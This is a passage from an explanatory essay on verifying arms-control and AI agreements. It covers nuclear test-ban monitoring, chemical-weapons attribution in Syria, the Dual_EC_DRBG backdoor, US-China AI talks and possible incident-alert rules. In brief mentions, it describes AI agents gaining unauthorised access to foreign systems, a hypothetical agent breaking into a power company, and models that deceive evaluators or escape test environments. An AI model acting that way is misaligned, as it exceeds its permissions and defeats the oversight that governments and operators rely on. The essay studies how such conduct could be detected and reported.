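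The United States had preferred the cable and the Soviet Union seismometers, and a new protocol signed in June 1990 allowed both. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use cables at the site and seismic stations on the host's territory. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed and several weeks after the last Soviet test.

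A power meter at State A's data centre could cause a similar dispute. Both states might accept the reading in watts but disagree about how much computing it represents, since Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used by the same type of operation can vary by a factor of two.

### Who delivers the verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs a network of about 300 stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. The organisation sends member states the data and lists of detected events, and can filter out events that look natural. It does not declare that a state has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to each government.

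This arrangement lets rivals use the same data without accepting each other's conclusions, and it keeps the organisation's technical staff out of political disputes. It also means a detection has no automatic consequences. If the treaty were in force, a state could ask for an inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's council would have to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An evenly divided council would therefore block an inspection under the test-ban treaty and allow one under the chemical convention.

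Investigators did reach conclusions in Syria. After an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people in April 2017, a mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. The mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible, but a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations did. In October 2017 it concluded that the Syrian government had released sarin, based partly on chemical traces in the samples that matched the government's former stockpile.

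Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the conclusion. It objected that the investigators had not visited the crater and had not controlled the samples from the moment of collection, and it argued that someone could have set off a bomb on the ground to frame the government. Part of the objection identified a real gap, since the investigators had considered the site too dangerous to visit. But more precise chemical analysis could not have refuted the claim that someone had staged the attack, just as a more accurate alarm would not have convinced State C. Russia vetoed proposals to extend the joint body's mandate, and the body closed.

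In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. In 2023 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018. Two former OPCW inspectors had already disputed the organisation's handling of the Douma evidence, but its leadership stood by its conclusions. Russia and the Syrian government of the time, which had opposed giving the OPCW this authority, rejected the finding.

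### Tools that one side designed

Governments can also distrust the cryptographic algorithms built into an instrument. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-256, the hash function used in the earlier examples, and the US standards institute NIST published it. US federal agencies have to use cryptography that NIST approves. China has its own algorithms, including the hash function SM3 and the signature method SM2, and requires approved cryptography in many government and critical systems. Researchers have studied SHA-256 and SM3 for years without publishing a practical way to break either.

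The two countries are also developing separate standards for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. NIST published its first three in August 2024, and a Chinese standards institute began its own search for algorithms in February 2025.

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair shows why a government might distrust a rival's standard. In 2006 NIST approved this method of generating random numbers, which uses two fixed constants, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

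```
output  =  s × Q
next s  =  s × P
```

This special kind of multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to undo, so the output normally doesn't reveal *s*. But whoever chose the constants could have started with a secret number *d* and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. Multiplying the output by *d* then gives *d* × *s* × *Q*, which equals *s* × *P*, the next secret number. That person could predict all later outputs from one. If State B chose its samples with such a generator and State A knew *d*, State A could work out which records it needed to keep accurate.

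Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the weakness in 2007. Nobody could tell from the published standard whether anyone knew *d*. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using it and later withdrew it. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Someone had replaced a constant in its version of the generator, apparently to exploit the same weakness.

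The affair gave China a concrete reason to doubt American standards. It also gives American experts a reason to ask where the constants in Chinese standards come from.

Chips have drawn similar suspicion. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

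NVIDIA had no accepted way to prove this. China's concern had some basis, since Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. American officials have been similarly suspicious of Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American network operators to avoid Huawei, although its public report did not document a backdoor in the company's products.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

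When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

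The US and Chinese governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two statements otherwise describe the outcome in similar terms.

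On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the United States and China to keep competing. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

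China says it wants to continue its dialogue with the United States based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, but with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It also objects to American limits on chip sales, and on 4 December its foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

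#### What happened in November

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. On 20 November Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The same day, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

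The public record supports only part of this account. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's summary says both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The same article describes a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the two governments later disagree about what they promised in Shenzhen, they will have no joint text to consult.

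They scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

#### What counts as an incident

The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, what they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts interviewed by VOA suggested several types of incident that the channel could cover:

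| Possible reason for an alert | Suggested by | What the states would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country | Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | whether a brief, harmless intrusion counts |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | how much harm is serious, and whether to warn before it occurs |
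| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | how to tell an accident from an attack |

Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an official could answer the hotline without knowing what had happened.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has called for shared terms for AI risks, which would be useful because the Chinese and US governments emphasise different dangers. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes a September article in which China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, put threats to political security first, including the use of deepfakes to spread political rumours. Bessent has emphasised uncontrollable agents and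 misuse by groups outside government. Beijing might therefore report a flood of fake political videos as a serious AI incident, while Washington might not think it belonged in the channel.

The two countries do share some concerns, though. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the risks listed in a Chinese government framework include models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. American AI companies have raised similar concerns. The two countries differ more over who may inspect a model, and when.

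Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, but the rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed such a role, which American law does not require. He combines it with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge the proposal by its effects on competition as well as on safety.

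Shared terms would not make an alert believable. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the call gives Beijing almost no reason to change its mind. Records could help more, if the company had committed to its training logs before the break-in. It could then open the entries that show what task it had given the agent, and Beijing would know nobody had written them afterwards as an excuse.

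### Joint experiments before an agreement

The 1988 experiment worked because both countries measured the same explosions. In 1986, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had already set up seismometers near the Soviet test site, although their governments still disagreed about verification.

Two states could run a similar trial on a small AI cluster. In each of 100 sessions, a coin toss would decide whether State A's engineers hid a training run, and State B's engineers would then judge whether there was one. Both states would have the same figures for detection and false alarms, but the figures would be rough. If State B caught 47 of 50 hidden runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 99 per cent.

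State A might also save its best method of cheating for later and use the trial to learn which methods fail. The results would go out of date faster than those from 1988, because data centres change their chips and software, while the rock under a test site stays the same. The states would therefore need to repeat the trial regularly. They should also invite governments like State C to take part, since figures from a trial it did not witness would do little to reduce its suspicion of State B.

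### Agreed steps after an alarm

The negotiators of the 1974 treaty expected mistakes. They recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either country could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement could go further and set deadlines:

1. Within an hour, both states preserve all records and readings from around the time of the alarm.
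2. Within three days, State A explains the alarm and opens the relevant records.
3. Within a week, a second team repeats the check with different equipment.
4. If the discrepancy remains, inspectors visit the site.
5. The governments judge the findings and choose from a list of responses in the treaty.

The repeat check in step 3 is valuable even to governments that started with very different estimates of the chance of cheating. If the check is as accurate as the first alarm and independent of it, finding nothing returns State C's estimate from 16 per cent to 1 per cent and State D's from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. If it also indicates cheating, State C's estimate rises to 78 per cent and State D's to more than 99 per cent.

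As with random sampling, a refusal to cooperate has to count against State A. Governments must also be willing to use the procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but in its first 25 years no member requested one.

### Parallel instruments

If neither state trusts the other's hash function, State A could fingerprint every record with two, one from each state: SHA-256 and SM3. To replace a record unnoticed, State A would need different data that matched both fingerprints, so State B would be safe as long as one of the functions was sound. But secrecy would be weaker, because a flaw in either function might reveal something about the data.

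The states could also install two alarms, one from each side. They would then need a rule for combining the results. If each alarm has the accuracy assumed earlier and their errors are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Rule for a finding | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 95% | 5% |
| Either alarm is enough | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| Both alarms must sound | 90.25% | 0.25% |

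These figures assume that both states supply honest instruments. If a finding requires both alarms to sound, State A can block it by supplying an alarm that never sounds. If one alarm is enough, State B can accuse State A whenever it likes. A disagreement between the instruments should therefore start an investigation rather than produce a finding, as in Cankaya's sealed room. A third instrument could break ties, but only if both states trusted its supplier.

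Chinese laboratories increasingly rely on domestic chips, which will make parallel instruments harder to build. According to Gulf News, Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. Cankaya's software for exact replays imitates how NVIDIA chips round numbers, so someone would have to develop and test an equivalent for Chinese hardware, and both countries would have to accept it.

### Rules limited to facts that machines can check

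The states could also avoid some arguments by writing narrower rules. Enforcing "no dangerous training" requires a judgement about what is dangerous, while "no group of 128 chips may send out more than 100 megabits per second" can be checked by measurement. A narrow rule moves much of the argument to the negotiations, where experts can debate whether the limit is a good proxy for the danger before any state is accused of breaking it. But the 150-kiloton limit was also precise, and the two governments still quarrelled for years because the treaty did not settle how to measure yield. Such a rule should therefore specify the instrument, the conversion formula and the margin of error as well as the limit.

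The incident channel could use a similar rule, requiring each government to send an alert within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run by one of its companies had entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Software could check the time of the alert against committed logs. Deciding whether the agent had permission could still require a statement from the system's owner.

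Human control of military AI is much harder to measure. A weapons system could refuse to fire unless two officers signed the order with secret keys. The signatures would show that someone used the keys, but officers who approved every recommendation within two seconds would still satisfy the rule. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.
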